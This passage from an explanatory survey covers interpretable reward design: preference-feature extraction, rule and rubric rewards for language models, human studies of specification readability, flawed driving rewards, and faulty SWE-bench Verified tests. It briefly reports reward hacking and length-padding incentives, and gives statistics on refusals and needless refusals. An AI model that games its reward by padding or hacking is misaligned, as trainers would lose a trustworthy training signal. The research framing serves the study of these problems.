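ICAI uses a language model to suggest what might matter. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) first finds recurring differences between answers, then uses a language model to name them. Its method, WIMHF, subtracts the embedding of one answer in a pair from the embedding of the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe its input with only a few active features, then represents this difference. It has 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active for a typical pair.

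A language model compares five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. To check the description, another model uses it to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the labels correlate significantly with the feature's values. Finally, they estimate each feature's effect with

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length and σ is the same function as in the reward trees. The estimated weight β shows how strongly the feature predicts the choice once length is taken into account.

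In data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets may train a model on contradictory preferences. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful LMArena examples, the trained model's safety score improved by 37 percent with no loss in general performance.

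The features are also useful before anyone labels the data because they show how the answers differ, and annotators can't express a preference about something that never varies. PRISM's answers come from 21 models and often differ in whether they engage with a controversial question. In another dataset, Community Alignment, one model writes four answers with diverse values, so the answers differ more in content.

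WIMHF avoids the executor problem because its weights are explicit, but its detectors are harder to inspect than its weights. A detector's short description only approximates what the embedding model and autoencoder respond to, and Movva and colleagues recommend treating the description as a starting point and looking at examples. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right.

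Other researchers use sparse features in the reward model. *SparseRM* (2025) takes features from inside a language model and trains a small reward model on them. On a truthfulness dataset, four of the ten most important features related to judging statements, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks". *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) has GPT-4o describe each feature from texts that activate it, then sorts the features by whether they go with or against human preferences. These features help produce the reward, so they are closer to the actual computation than a constitution written afterwards, but their descriptions are still a language model's interpretation.

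### Rules from a model's reasoning

*AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) extracts principles from longer explanations. Wang and Xiong give the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a preference pair, identify the preferred answer and prompt the model to justify the preference. The model then extracts rules from its own chain of reasoning, and a final step merges similar rules, leaving 1 to 2 percent of the original number. Their main experiment used 256 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by language models.

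During training, a smaller judge decides whether each answer satisfies each rule. The rule-based reward is the share of rules that the answer satisfies, rescaled and added to the score of an ordinary neural reward model.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the trained model beat GPT-4's answers 21.6 percent of the time after a correction for length. A model trained the same way without the rules won 15.1 percent of the time, or 16.8 percent with settings tuned to control length. The improvement was much smaller on UltraFeedback, where the win rate against a common baseline was 77.2 percent with the rules and 75.9 percent without them. Wang and Xiong also report less reward hacking than with the learned reward model alone.

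However, the published rules don't fully describe what the judge rewarded. Wang and Xiong changed the judge's prompt so that an answer passes a rule only if it is also concise. For example, someone reading a rule about factual accuracy wouldn't know that a long, accurate answer could fail it. The judge was also somewhat inconsistent. When it repeated each decision 100 times with random sampling, its more common verdict accounted for about 84 percent of the repetitions.

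### Is a good predictor the reason?

In the ICAI experiments, the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted 57 percent of choices in Chatbot Arena and 58 percent in PRISM. Hardly anyone would give this as their reason for choosing a response. As with the raters who like long answers, the labels alone don't show the actual reason. Findeis and colleagues stress that their method finds correlations, and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well.

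AutoRule's use of a chain of reasoning doesn't solve this problem. DeepSeek-R1 is given the annotator's choice before it starts reasoning, so its justification may be sensible without matching the annotator's reasons.

Movva and colleagues compared their features with explanations that annotators had written for 5,000 choices. A language model matched the explanation to at least one of the four active features in 60.4 percent of cases, compared with 33.3 percent for four random inactive features. This is evidence that the features capture some of what people believe they care about, but weaker evidence about their actual reasons, since people often describe their own reasoning inaccurately.

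A better test would be to change only an answer's length or formatting and ask the same people to choose again. If shortening an answer without removing information didn't change their choices, length was probably a proxy for something else.

How much this matters depends on how the principle will be used. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the annotators' choices. A developer who wants to know what training will reward should therefore take the "overly lengthy" principle seriously, even if no annotator believed in it. But using extracted principles as a new reward requires knowing the annotators' reasons, because rewarding length directly would encourage padding.

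### How many labels could a perfect constitution predict?

An accuracy of 65 percent sounds poor, but labels contain mistakes that no constitution could predict.

Suppose that a constitution picks the truly preferred answer with probability a, and that a labeller independently picks the wrong one with probability ε. The constitution then matches a share of the labels equal to

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

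If, hypothetically, a quarter of the labels were wrong, a constitution that is right 80 percent of the time would match 65 percent of them, and a perfect one would match 75 percent. A one-point gain in measured accuracy would therefore represent a two-point gain in true accuracy. This calculation assumes that labeling mistakes are independent of the principles, which may not be true of real data.

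Movva and colleagues estimate how much of the preference data is predictable by training a neural reward model on it. They measure performance with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Their sparse, readable features reached 0.672 on average and the reward model 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The reward model isn't a true upper limit, because a better model might find more signal.

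Henneking and Beger's results are also consistent with clearer differences being easier to predict. ICAI reproduced 92 percent of their synthetic labels, 71 percent of the labels for UltraFeedback pairs in which one answer's rating was at least two points higher on a five-point scale, and 61 percent of the harmlessness labels. However, the three datasets also differ in other ways, including how many principles lie behind the labels.

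Some apparent noise is disagreement between people. A constitution can't predict both labels when someone labels the same pair twice and changes her mind. But if two people consistently make opposite choices, a separate constitution for each could predict both, while a shared one must get one of them wrong. In the PRISM experiment, group A's constitution favoured concise answers and matched only 38 percent of group B's labels, which is worse than guessing. The researchers chose these groups for their unusual preferences, so most groups will differ less. Having the same people label some pairs twice would show how many of the errors come from inconsistency and how many from differences between people.

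## How are rubrics generated from examples and used as rewards?

ICAI sometimes produced principles that were too specific for a constitution, such as ones about a single hot sauce. A rubric can be that specific because it usually serves only one prompt. The drawback is that every new prompt needs its own rubric, so researchers have trained language models to write rubrics, often using preference pairs as examples.

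### From criteria to a reward

Suppose again that somebody asks how to get red wine out of a wool coat. A rubric for this question might have four criteria. The last column shows a judge's verdicts on one answer.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to blot the stain, not rub it | 3 | yes |
| Warns against hot water | 3 | no |
| Gives the steps in order | 2 | yes |
| Uses fewer than 150 words | 1 | yes |

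The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns,

R = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and vₖ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. This answer gets (3 + 2 + 1)/9 = 0.67.

A common way to train on such rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the judge scores each one. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and answers that score below it less likely. If four answers earn 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, the average is 0.67, so training favours the first, discourages the last and does neither to the other two. Another method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses a rubric or another source of preferences to pick the better answer in a pair, then makes it more likely relative to the worse one.

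*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with finer scores. Its judge rates each criterion from 1 to 10, and the ratings are rescaled to between 0 and 1. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) scores answers to questions about images. Its judge gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the method takes the median of three attempts and adds up the weighted scores without dividing by the total weight.

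Dividing by the total weight never changes which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher, but it does change the gap between their scores. That matters if training requires a minimum gap, as it does when Yu and colleagues select DPO pairs. In their undivided sum, failing a criterion with a weight of 3 always lowers the score by 3 points. After division, it would lower the score by 0.33 if the weights add up to 9, but only by 0.1 if they add up to 30. Yu and colleagues also require the better answer to earn full credit on most of the essential criteria, so it can't make up for a serious error with several minor merits.

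Many systems give a judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall verdict instead of adding up scores for each criterion. This lets the judge consider how the criteria interact. For example, a missing warning about hot water matters less if the answer recommends cold water. But nobody can recompute the verdict from the rubric, and two judges may weigh the missing warning differently, just as Clifford and colleagues' executors disagreed about the same principles.

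### Criteria written by hand or from a reference answer

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards are an early example of the explicit sum. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wrote propositions such as "the answer contains an apology" and "the answer is judgmental towards the user". A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true of an answer. The researchers fitted weights for these probabilities using examples of better and worse answers, and added the weighted sum to the score of an ordinary reward model. On a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, the trained model scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. As in Zhou and Li's reward programs, people wrote the conditions, and only the numbers were learned from examples.

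Hand-written propositions work for refusals because the same few conditions apply to many prompts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write new criteria for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. If the reference answer to a medical question names a particular test, the rubric can require that test. In the paper's medical experiments, a single overall score from a judge given the whole rubric worked better than adding up the scores for each criterion. The method needs a good answer to every training prompt, and such answers are expensive in specialised fields.

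HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, shows how much work it takes for experts to write the criteria themselves. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric, and 262 physicians helped create it. Responses can lose points for harmful content. Researchers mainly use HealthBench to test models, since few could afford to produce rubrics this way for a large training set.

### Criteria written from a preference pair

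Preference pairs are cheaper, and large collections already exist. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, turn them into rubrics in three steps:

1. A language model sees a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, and writes criteria that explain the difference. Some are hard rules, which the prompt states explicitly, and others are principles, such as sound reasoning.
2. The same model judges the pair again with the rubric in front of it. If it doesn't choose the answer with the preferred label, the researchers discard the rubric. This is the consistency filter.
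3. The remaining rubrics train two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One learns to write a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other learns to compare two answers using that rubric.

In one published example, the prompt was to write a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two reward models without rubrics chose the longer answer, which broke the limit. The OpenRubrics rubric generator listed the limit as a hard rule, and its judge chose the shorter answer because it met that rule.

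The labels sometimes come from models instead of people. For science and medicine, Liu, Xu and colleagues had several models answer each prompt and used two neural reward models to pick the best and worst answers. The rubrics for those prompts therefore explain the choices of opaque networks, the kind of model that readable rules are supposed to replace.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds an analysis step before writing the rubric. A large model analyses each of two answers separately on the dimensions that matter for the prompt, such as logic or safety, and must quote the passages that support each point. It then compares the two analyses and writes a short rubric that accounts for the difference. After a consistency filter, 3,000 examples are enough to train a rubric writer based on Qwen3-8B.

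CDRRM's rubric writer sees the prompt and both answers. In one example, a user asked for an executive summary of a website, and one answer broke off mid-sentence. The first rule in the rubric was that the summary must not be cut off mid-sentence. Someone who had seen only the prompt would probably not have thought of this rule. It is sensible, but it largely decides which answer wins. Such a rubric also can't be written until the answers exist, and the same answer may be judged by different rules when it is paired with a different answer.

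*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which builds on the OpenRubrics approach but replaces the filter with reinforcement learning. It trains the rubric writer and the judge in turns. The judge trains first, with the writer fixed, and receives one reward for returning the known label and another for addressing every criterion. The writer then trains with the judge fixed, and receives 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the known label and 0 otherwise. Training the writer first lowered the average benchmark score from 74.8 to 72.4, and leaving out the reward for addressing every criterion lowered it to 72.6.

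Lv and colleagues also train their writer by reinforcement learning, but use the explicit weighted sum. They collected 5,651 pairs of long research reports and had three experts compare each pair. The writer gains 1 if the preferred report gets the higher sum and loses 1 otherwise. It also loses 1 for a badly formatted rubric and gets a score from a language model for coherence, coverage and relevance.

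*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the idea to image generation and editing without training a rubric writer. A model that can read images writes five candidate rubrics for each preference pair, and a second model call checks them. A rubric that fails gets up to five revisions. A language model then merges the rubrics that pass into one for the whole task, so the result is closer to a constitution. The method worked with as few as 100 preference pairs.

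### What the consistency filter lets through

A rubric passes the filter if a judge using it returns the known label. This test is fairly weak because the judge may have chosen the same label without the rubric. Liu, Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B without a rubric picked the preferred answer 76.4 percent of the time on average across three benchmarks. On pairs like those, a rubric consisting only of "prefer the better answer" would pass about three times out of four.

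Rubrics that fail can be revised and rechecked up to five times, which makes the test even easier to pass. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, 87 percent of rubrics passed the first time, and fewer than 4 percent failed every revision. This low discard rate doesn't demonstrate quality, although the paper presents the figures as evidence that the process is stable. If each check were a coin toss, only one rubric in 64 would fail the first check and all five revisions.

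Even with a perfect judge, a rubric that merely rationalises the label can pass. Suppose a labeller rejected an answer about the wool coat because it recommended hot water. The preferred answer was also longer, numbered its steps and opened with a greeting. A rubric that rewards greetings would pass because it picks the right answer for this pair. When the model that writes the rubric already knows the label, as in AutoRule, it can always find some reason to favour the preferred answer.

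The filter also makes labelling errors worse. If the labeller chose the wrong answer, the filter rejects an accurate rubric and keeps one that favours that answer.

Tests on new preference pairs can expose some of these rationalisations. The rubric writers in OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM see only the prompt, so they can't tailor a rubric to the winning answer, and a coincidence from one training pair won't help them on the next. Xu and colleagues tested this on WritingPreferenceBench, a set of creative-writing comparisons, a domain none of the models had trained on. Rubric-ARM scored 63.2, OpenRubrics 60.3, and RM-R1, a reward model that reasons before it chooses, 59.8. This is modest evidence that the learned criteria carry over. The test is less informative for CDRRM, because its rubric writer sees both new answers and can rationalise again.

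A rubric can predict people's preferences while giving the wrong reason for them. Testing it on new examples of the same kind won't reveal the mistake if the wrong reason fits those examples too. For example, if people favour long answers in both the training and the test data, a rubric that rewards "thorough detail" can match their preferences in both, even though they are responding to length.

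It is also unclear whether the judge uses the rubric at all. Liu, Yan and colleagues randomly deleted a few criteria from the rubrics in existing training data and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy stayed between 95.2 and 95.7 percent. They conclude that many criteria are redundant, which is plausible, since most rubrics had at least seven. But accuracy would also have stayed stable if the model made little use of the criteria.

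*Auto-Rubric as Reward* provides clearer evidence that a rubric doesn't fully determine a judge's verdict. Without a rubric, the Qwen3-VL-8B judge agreed with people on 84.5 percent of image pairs in their original order, but on only 49.9 percent when the images were swapped. Adding a rubric narrowed this gap only from 34.6 to 31.6 points, so at least 31.6 percent of the verdicts still depended on which image came first. The gap fell to 10.3 points when the model that wrote the rubrics also saw examples of human choices with reasons.

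A stricter filter would test each rubric on other pairs of answers to the same prompt. The rubric that rewards greetings would soon fail, because a greeting and good advice don't always occur together. Researchers could also give the judge a rubric from an unrelated prompt. If the judge still returned the known label, the original rubric's success would be very weak evidence that the rubric was good.

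### Accuracy on new preference pairs

The table compares each method with a baseline that uses the same underlying model. The rows use different test data, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Test | Baseline | Baseline score | With learned rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | Ten benchmark scores | Untrained model writes rubrics and judges | 57.7 | 70.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | The same ten | Untrained model writes rubrics and judges | 58.9 | 74.8 |
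| CDRRM | Three benchmarks | Same judge, no rubric | 76.4 | 85.8 |
| Lv and colleagues | Research reports | Untrained model writes rubrics | 58.5 | 65.7 |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | Human choices between images | Same judge, no rubric | 67.2 | 70.2 |

The first two baselines are the same model, but its score is 57.7 in one paper and 58.9 in the other. On a benchmark of precise instructions, the scores are 8.1 and 21.9, so differences of a few points on a single benchmark may not mean much.

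The best competitor of similar size to OpenRubrics scored 61.7, but a 14-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 scored 71.7, slightly more than OpenRubrics. Rubric-ARM reached 76.2 when it combined five judgments on each pair by voting, still below the 78.5 of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model not trained on these rubrics. Learned rubrics are therefore attractive mainly because they let a small open model judge almost as well as a much larger one.

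Lv and colleagues made the research reports a harder test by keeping only the two best reports for each question. General rubrics written by people scored 48.8 percent, no better than guessing, and rubrics by GPT-5 scored 60.8 percent. The trained writer's rubrics scored 65.7 percent, nearly five points higher than GPT-5's, a difference of about 28 of the roughly 565 test pairs. Most of the gain came from the reward for matching human choices, since a writer trained on that reward alone reached 64.8 percent.

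Two experts agreed on 71.4 percent of pairs, and Lv and colleagues treat this as a practical upper bound on the score. That is right if experts disagree only when neither report is better. If they instead make mistakes equally often on every pair, each must pick the better report about 83 percent of the time to produce that level of agreement. The labels are majority votes of three experts, so they would then be right 92 percent of the time, and a perfect rubric would match them that often. The real limit lies somewhere between 71.4 and 92 percent, so the trained writer may have much more room to improve than the paper suggests.

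### Effects on trained policies

As with GRACE's reward programs, accuracy doesn't guarantee a good training signal. Liu, Xu et al. and Xu et al. each trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chatbot, by DPO. The table compares the results by what chose the better answer in each training pair. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer follows formatting instructions. InfoBench has more open-ended instructions. The last column averages scores from two general chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

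| What chose the better answer | IFEval | InfoBench | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 41.0 |
| Skywork, a neural reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 47.9 |
| RLCF, with checklists from a prompted model | 78.6 | 84.1 | 44.1 |
| OpenRubrics | 79.5 | 83.0 | 48.6 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | 51.7 |

Rubrics helped most clearly on IFEval, where the neural reward model made the chatbot slightly worse. This makes sense because a rubric can list the prompt's stated requirements as hard rules. In general chat, OpenRubrics was less than a point ahead of Skywork. The older checklists scored highest on InfoBench, but their lead disappears if we use the 81.5 that OpenRubrics reports from its own test of the RLCF model.

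More accurate judges led to uneven improvements in the chatbots trained with them. Rubric-ARM's judge scored 4.7 points higher than OpenRubrics' judge. The resulting chatbot gained 3.1 points in general chat but only 0.9 on IFEval, and it scored 53.7 compared with 53.6 on WildBench, a collection of real user requests. In medicine, the OpenRubrics judge scored 68.3 on comparisons based on HealthBench, 16.5 points more than the untrained model. Training the chatbot with that judge raised the chatbot's HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8, while training it with a neural reward model raised the score to 22.5.

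Most of these experiments used a fixed set of pairs or a few rounds of new ones. Xu and colleagues also used Rubric-ARM as the reward during GRPO training, where it compared each new answer with a reference answer from the same policy, in both orders. The average score on instruction and chat benchmarks rose from 46.8 to 55.4 with Rubric-ARM as the reward, and to 52.3 with RM-R1.

Lv and colleagues trained agents that search the web and write reports, then tested them on the 100 questions of DeepResearch Bench. The starting agent scored 41.8. Training with general rubrics raised the score to 42.9, with GPT-5's rubrics to 43.4, and with rubrics from the rubric writer trained on human preferences to 49.3. The general rubrics helped a little even though they couldn't predict which of two good reports people preferred. An agent early in training also writes bad reports, and a crude rubric may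 be enough to tell those from good ones.

Yu and colleagues chose DPO pairs for questions about images in two ways, either using rubrics or checking only whether the final answer was correct. Rubrics raised the average on three benchmarks from 81.1 to 82.7, while checking only the final answer lowered it to 75.8. A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and a rubric can penalise the faulty steps.

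*Auto-Rubric as Reward* trained its policies on one binary verdict per pair of images, with a reward of 1 for the winner and a penalty of 0.1 for the loser. The image generator improved from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval, which checks whether the right objects appear in the image. The image editor improved much less, from 7.54 to 7.85 on a ten-point scale. Both comparisons are with the models before this training, so some of the improvement might have occurred using the same judge without a rubric.

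### The rubric, its writer or the judge?

The gains could come from the criteria themselves, from the knowledge of a stronger model that wrote them, or from a better judge. OpenRubrics' 12-point gain could have any of these causes, because training changed both the rubric writer and the judge. Testing the trained writer with the untrained judge, and the untrained writer with the trained judge, would separate their contributions. The trained judge should also be tested without a rubric, because it has learned from thousands of labelled comparisons and may now judge just as well without one.

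CDRRM comes closer by keeping the judge fixed. The judge, an untrained Qwen3-8B, scored 76.4 without a rubric, 79.0 with rubrics from a writer that had learned from the large model's direct attempts, and 85.8 with rubrics from the CDRRM writer, which were based on contrast profiles. The same large model supplied the training examples for both writers, so its strength alone can't explain the difference between them. But the CDRRM writer may have worked out which answer was better and passed that on to the judge as criteria. Researchers could test this by having the writer choose an answer directly. If it did as well as the writer and judge together, the rubric would be explaining the choice without making it more accurate.

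*Auto-Rubric as Reward* varied the model that wrote the rubric and kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Accuracy was 75.9 percent without a rubric, 77.5 with one from the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3 with one from GPT-5 and 79.2 with one from Gemini itself. Qwen's rubric provided just under half of the largest gain. Since Qwen is weaker than the judge, it probably didn't add much knowledge that the judge lacked, so having explicit criteria seems to have helped in itself, though the rest of the gain depended on which model wrote them.

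The stronger model's knowledge is a more likely explanation in the experiments of Yu and colleagues. Frontier models wrote the rubrics, and each criterion came with a reference answer, so the judge received facts about the image as well as a standard. Rubrics raised the smaller judge's average accuracy from 71.7 to 74.8 percent, while prompting it to reason step by step lowered accuracy to 69.2 percent. On one of the five benchmarks, however, rubrics lowered the accuracy of both judges tested, by 1.6 and 3.3 points.

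The best evidence that a rubric's content matters comes from report-writing agents. With the agent and its workflow unchanged, a rubric writer based on a 30-billion-parameter open model produced better results than GPT-5, so a stronger underlying model can't explain the improvement. The smaller model was trained on human preferences, but its training also used rubric scores from Qwen3-235B, the same judge that later scored the agents' reports. It may have learned which phrasings that judge applies reliably, an advantage GPT-5 didn't have. Scoring the same held-out reports with a different judge would show how much of the improvement comes from the criteria and how much from the match between writer and judge.

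## Can people tell what a readable rule will reward?

The main argument for readable rules is that people can check them and catch mistakes before training starts. Researchers have claimed this more often than they have tested it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable to humans. None of the papers had asked anyone except its own authors to interpret a specification.

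### Checking every possible run

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. The test used a game of capture the flag on a grid, which the blue team wins if it brings a flag home without running into a red agent. Participants saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical comparisons to operators like "always" and "eventually". They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could meet the specification. Each person did practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 cases and earned money for each correct answer.

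Participants got 45 percent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. That is better than the third they would have got by guessing randomly among the three answers, but worse than the roughly 50 percent they would have got by answering "valid" every time, since half of the specifications were valid.

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they also usually approved those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The same habit would lead to a mistake with the first maze formula if the designer wanted the door to stay shut until the robot has the key. Someone who stopped after finding the run "key, door" would approve the formula without noticing that it also allows "door, key, door".

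Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The format didn't significantly affect their accuracy, although they preferred the English. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, but all the specifications were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher (the rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.28). They were also very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. In the whole group, confidence was only slightly higher for correct answers, so asking reviewers how sure they are would hardly help find mistakes.

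The task was new to everyone, and Siu and colleagues note that formal-methods experts rarely check specifications by hand. It was also harder than predicting a rule's verdict on a single case. In an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues, students and researchers trained in temporal logic decided whether one run satisfied a formula. They did better, though they had more trouble with runs that violated the formula. So a person may be able to predict individual verdicts but still miss what the rule permits overall.

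### A reward made of four numbers

Simpler rules may be easier to get right. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied rewards made up of only four numbers. In its grid world, food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent's goal is to go without hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The designer chooses one reward for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

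Thirty people with a background in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Almost everyone chose something more elaborate. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy failed in at least one layout. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite ones.

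One participant gave the agent a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, although each number looks reasonable by itself. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in this participant's grid, and the agent is lucky enough to eat ten times before it gets thirsty. It earns about 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way to the food, 10 while eating and −9 on the way back, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. By staying at the water, it would earn 0.17 per step even if it were thirsty a tenth of the time.

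According to Booth and colleagues, 83 percent of the experts in the study talked about ranking the situations from best to worst, while only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. The experts treated their own rule as a way to grade each situation, but training maximises the total reward.

The participants also tended to fit the reward to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them tried a reward with which the DDQN algorithm accumulated 138,092 points during training, but submitted another with which it accumulated 1,031. The count of 15 uses a fairly broad definition of overfitting, because it includes anyone who had an earlier reward that did much better with any of the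 three algorithms.

A larger experiment without participants supports the finding. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the actual task. When they repeated the experiment with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.99, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They measured performance throughout training, so the rankings partly reflect how fast the agents learned. Even someone who understands a reward perfectly can't tell from its text how well it will train an agent, because that also depends on the discount factor.

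### Parked cars and crashed cars

Some faults become obvious once someone adds up the rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight sanity checks and applied them to rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars, ten of which they examined in detail. One check is whether a reward encourages a particular way of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, instead of measuring the outcome. At least 13 of the 19 publications had rewards that did this.

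Another check compares two outcomes that people find easy to rank. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA was

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

where d is the distance covered along the route in metres, v is the speed in km/h, and c is the collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two variables, s and o, are the shares of the car that are on the sidewalk and in the opposite lane. Each Δ is the change since the previous step, so over a whole drive only the total changes matter.

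Suppose the route is 1 km long, and the car is doing 60 km/h when it swerves fully into the opposite lane and is wrecked. Its return is

500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 × 1 − 2 × 1 ≈ 501

A parked car gets 0, far less than the crash, and a successful drive gets 1,003. For the crash to score lower than staying parked, the weight on damage would have to be more than 501, about 25 million times its published value. The formula is short and readable, but the problem is hard to see without choosing a drive and calculating its score.

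Of the nine rewards for which Knox and colleagues could do this calculation, seven gave the crash a higher return than the parked car, though one of the seven was for a racing game. The other two passed, but still tolerated a lot of crashes. One of them, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step. A crash halfway across comes to −10.1, waiting until time runs out to −1 and a successful crossing to 0.8, which is the right order. To find the risk at which driving is exactly as good as waiting, solve

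0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

for the probability of success, p. The answer is 0.835, so a car that crashed once for every five successful crossings would do about as well as one that never moved. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

These calculations required assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and they left out discounting. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers for the missing details. A reader with only the published formula couldn't have worked out the returns.

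The checks also depend on someone thinking of the right pair of outcomes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can check by hand whether a driving reward encourages any undesired behaviour, and calls for automatic tests. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the comparison of outcomes into a score for how well a reward's ranking matches a person's. The paper warns that the score could mislead designers if the preferences people give don't reflect what they really believe.

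### Inspecting learned rewards

Michaud and colleagues point out that when a trained policy behaves badly, the reward may be wrong or the training may have failed. Inspecting the reward directly can help separate the two. They inspected neural rewards with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the network's output. The maps helped them form guesses, but the highlighted pixels don't necessarily matter for behaviour. For example, the reward network for the game Seaquest relied on the score display, but a policy trained on the network's noisy output without the score still played fairly well.

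This is partly because very different rewards can have the same best policy, as with potential-based shaping in the maze. A saliency map of the shaped reward would highlight the key at every step, even though the shaping doesn't change what the robot should do. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) proposes rewriting a learned reward as a simpler equivalent one before anyone looks at it, and reports that the result is often much easier to understand. The same step could help people read written rules that contain shaping.

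### Public tests that reject correct code

Coding benchmarks are a good test of whether openness is enough, because their rules are programs that anyone can read and run. SWE-bench takes problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, which must then pass all of a set of tests that the model doesn't see. After finding faults in the original benchmark, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, three to a problem, and in August 2024 it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

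OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of those 500 problems. OpenAI chose the ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each. In 82 of them (59.4 percent), the tests or the description had serious faults. That share can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because problems that a strong model keeps failing are more likely to be faulty. Even if all the other problems were sound, the 82 would make up 16 percent of the benchmark.

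The most common fault, found in 35.5 percent of the audited problems, was a test that required an unnecessary detail. In one problem from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, a problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

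The engineers who selected the 500 problems had been looking for faults like these and missed them. The later reviewers may have done better partly because they could focus on problems the model had failed. But choosing problems this way mostly reveals tests that are too strict. If a test is too lenient, wrong solutions pass, and reviewers have no failure to investigate.

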